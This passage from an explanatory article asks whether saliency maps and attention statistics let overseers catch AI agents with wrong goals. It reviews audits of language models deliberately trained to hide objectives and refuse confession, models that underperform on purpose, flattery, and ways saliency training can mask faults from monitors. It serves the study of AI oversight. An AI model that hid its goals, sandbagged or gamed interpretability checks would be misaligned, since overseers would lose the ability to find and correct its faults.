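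*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) is more optimistic and argues that some explanations may be effective at detecting unknown faults. It also compares explanations from faulty and normal networks, but an overseer usually has only the network under review. A difference that researchers can measure in an experiment may therefore be no use in practice.

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier, on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). Some had been warned about possible faults. Among those who had not, the median rating for the faulty classifier was 3 with saliency maps and 4 with predictions alone. The maps seem to have made people more cautious, but not enough to reject the classifier. People who had been warned still gave it a median of 3 with saliency maps. Only TCAV, which tests whether a network responds to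 a concept that the user names, brought the median down to 2.

An attention profile has an extra disadvantage here, because it counts the hospital tag's saliency as background if nobody has labelled the tag. Reporting the background's share of saliency would help a little, because a sudden rise would suggest that the network had started to use something unlabelled. Someone would still have to look at the maps to find out what.

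### Audits of models with planted behaviour

Researchers have recently run much larger tests of this kind on language models. They train a model to have a hidden behaviour, then see whether an investigator with some tools can find it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four human teams found the hidden objective in an audit that Samuel Marks and colleagues published in 2025. In another 2025 study, investigators who could only send prompts and read replies could not identify models that deliberately underperformed.

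Marks and colleagues' audit used, among other tools, a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a network's activity into features that people can try to interpret. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) describes how teams found the objective by inspecting these features. This is encouraging for tools that look inside a model, but the result comes from one model and a few teams.

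Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the human teams with an AI investigator to repeat the test many times. They made 56 models with 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and trained the models not to confess. The investigator had 16 attempts at each model with each set of tools. It could make ten guesses per attempt, and one correct guess counted as a success.

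The investigator succeeded 35.5% of the time with ordinary chat alone. The best tools used a second AI system to produce many varied prompts, without reading or changing the model's internal activity, and had success rates between 51.6% and 58.0%. Tools that did read or change internal activity raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models that were easiest to audit, but lowered it by almost 4 percentage points on models with stronger training against confession. None of the 13 sets of tools included saliency maps, so the study is only indirect evidence about them.

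A tool can contain the right information and still not help. For one model that was sceptical of AI regulation, sparse autoencoder features raised the investigator's success from 1 attempt in 16 to 8 in 16. In another case, the features pointed to programming problems, which were directly relevant to the hidden behaviour, but the investigator didn't work out what the model was doing. Some tools also distracted the investigator from questions that would have succeeded. An attention profile could similarly distract an overseer by drawing them to the most salient object instead of the most important one.

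#### Do the tools improve predictions?

In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested added value more directly, using behaviour that nobody had planted. In one example, a language model misread a short piece of code in 26 of 30 attempts. After they renamed two variables, it made the mistake once in 30. They collected thousands of experiments like this and asked another AI system to predict whether a given edit would change a model's behaviour. Sometimes the predictor saw only the conversation, and sometimes it could also use one of three tools that read the model's activations.

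None of the three tools improved the predictions, even though all of them had helped in earlier audits of planted behaviour. Their outputs usually mentioned both the feature that the edit changed and the behaviour. But for edits that did change behaviour, one tool's output stated that the feature caused the behaviour in only 0.6% of cases. The predictor had to guess the cause from the feature and behaviour appearing together, much as a viewer does with a saliency map.

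The same design would work for attention statistics. Researchers could show two groups of people recordings of an agent playing, and give only one group the agent's attention profile. Both groups would predict what happens when the opponent stops moving or the bricks change colour. If the group with the profile predicts better, the profile has given them useful information. The researchers would need to include many changes that have no effect, because otherwise people could do well by always predicting that a change will disrupt the agent's play.

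#### How representative are planted behaviours?

A planted behaviour may be easier to find than one that develops by accident. Szablewski and colleagues used seven methods to train language models to have the same harmless quirks, such as preferring Italian food, and adjusted the training so that the models showed each quirk about equally often. The training method still greatly affected how easily tools could detect a quirk. Quirks were often harder to detect when the researchers mixed them into a normal stage of training, which is probably closer to how unwanted behaviour arises. They were usually much harder to detect in models that had learned them by imitating another model.

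An audit may also measure how openly a model shows its planted behaviour. *How to train your model organism* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.79 between how often a model voiced its planted bias and how often an auditor without access to the model's internals found that bias. Planted behaviours also do not always appear reliably. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) checked 13 AuditBench models against criteria fixed in advance, and only seven passed. To pass, a model had to show its behaviour in more than half of its responses to relevant prompts, and clearly more often than the ordinary version of the model did.

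One team should use several training methods to give game agents different goals, and confirm with behavioural tests that the agents pursue them. A second team that doesn't know which agent has which goal should then try to identify the goals from attention statistics. Greydanus and colleagues came closest to this when they showed students saliency maps of agents trained to use hint pixels, but the students had only two agents to compare.

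### What is a warning worth?

Suppose an overseer has 1,000 agents and 20 of them pursue a wrong goal. An attention statistic flags 80% of those 20, but it also flags 10% of the other 980.

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong goal | 16 | 4 |
| Intended goal | 98 | 882 |

Only 16 of the 114 flags are right, or 14%. Most of the flags fall on good agents because good agents far outnumber bad ones. For half the flags to be right, the statistic could wrongly flag no more than about 1.6% of the good agents. To be reasonably confident of a rate that low, researchers would have to test about 180 good agents without a false alarm. Beylier and colleagues used far fewer agents in most of their experiments, and they do not report error rates of this kind.

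Whether 14% is good enough depends on what the overseer does next.

The statistic could be quite useful for choosing which agents to test. Suppose a behavioural test detects 95% of agents with a wrong goal and wrongly fails 1% of the others, and its errors are unrelated to those of the statistic. Testing only the 114 flagged agents would find about 15 of the 20 agents with a wrong goal, with about one false alarm. Testing all 1,000 would find 19, with about ten false alarms. Using the statistic therefore saves 886 tests but misses about four more agents with a wrong goal. That might be worthwhile if each test takes a month, but the overseer should test every agent if each test takes a second.

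**As supporting evidence**, a flag raises the probability that an agent has a wrong goal, because bad agents are eight times as likely to be flagged as good ones. If behavioural tests leave the overseer thinking an agent is equally likely to be good or bad, a flag raises the probability of a wrong goal to 8/9, or 89%. This again assumes that errors in the behavioural tests and the attention statistics are independent. If both come from games in which the ball and the opponent's paddle are always level, they could share the same mistake, and 89% would be too high.

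An overseer who relied on the statistic alone would reject 98 good agents to remove 16 bad ones, and would approve four bad agents without further checks. An overseer might accept this for agents that play games. For agents that could do serious harm, the statistic would have to meet all seven requirements on agents similar to those under review.

### When saliency becomes a training target

If maps show that a model is looking at the wrong thing, it is tempting to train the model until the maps look right. Gong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Saliency-R1*, did this with models that answer questions about images. They were concerned that such models rely too much on text and sometimes describe things that are not in the picture. They used 8,080 questions, each with a box around the part of the image that mattered, and rewarded the models for placing their saliency inside the box:

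$$\text{alignment} = \frac{\text{saliency inside the box}}{\text{saliency over the whole image}}$$

This is an attention statistic with a single labelled object. The total reward was the alignment score plus up to one point for a correct answer and one for the right format. For each question, a model produced eight answers, and training favoured those with above-average rewards. If all eight were correct and properly formatted, their rewards differed only in the alignment score. Training also rescaled the rewards within each group, so alignment scores that differed by 0.02 could have as much influence as scores that differed by 0.6.

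Gong and colleagues report that the training improved both the models' reasoning and their overall performance. They acknowledge that their maps may not be the most faithful available, because they chose a method fast enough to use in training. The method counts only the direct contributions of image regions to each word. In a deletion test on the original 3-billion-parameter model, the maps did about as well as established methods or better.

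But that test cannot show whether the maps remained faithful after the model was rewarded for how they looked. The alignment score could rise because the model relies more on the boxed region, or because the maps have become a worse guide to what it relies on. To tell these apart, an experimenter could cover the boxed region, then cover an equal area elsewhere instead, and compare the effects on the answer. If the training worked as intended, covering the box should damage the answer more than it did before training.

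Scores are hard to compare between questions because they depend on the size of the box. If a box covers 40% of the image, a map with equal saliency everywhere scores 0.4. The reward also discourages attention outside the box, even when it would be useful, such as when the surroundings can help identify a blurry object.

Suppose a developer rewards a Pong agent for saliency on the ball. The agent might learn to use the ball, or it might keep using the opponent's paddle while its attention profile improves. In the second case, training would have hidden the fault without fixing it. A milder form of this problem can arise without such a reward, because a developer who trains 100 agents and keeps the one with the best-looking profile will tend to choose one whose profile is misleadingly good. Sarpong and Commey note that people can also deliberately make saliency maps misleading while barely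 changing a model's predictions.

Before treating an agent's attention profile as evidence, an overseer should find out whether anyone used saliency to train or select the agent. If so, the overseer will need a test that wasn't used for either purpose, such as a game in which the opponent's paddle no longer follows the ball.
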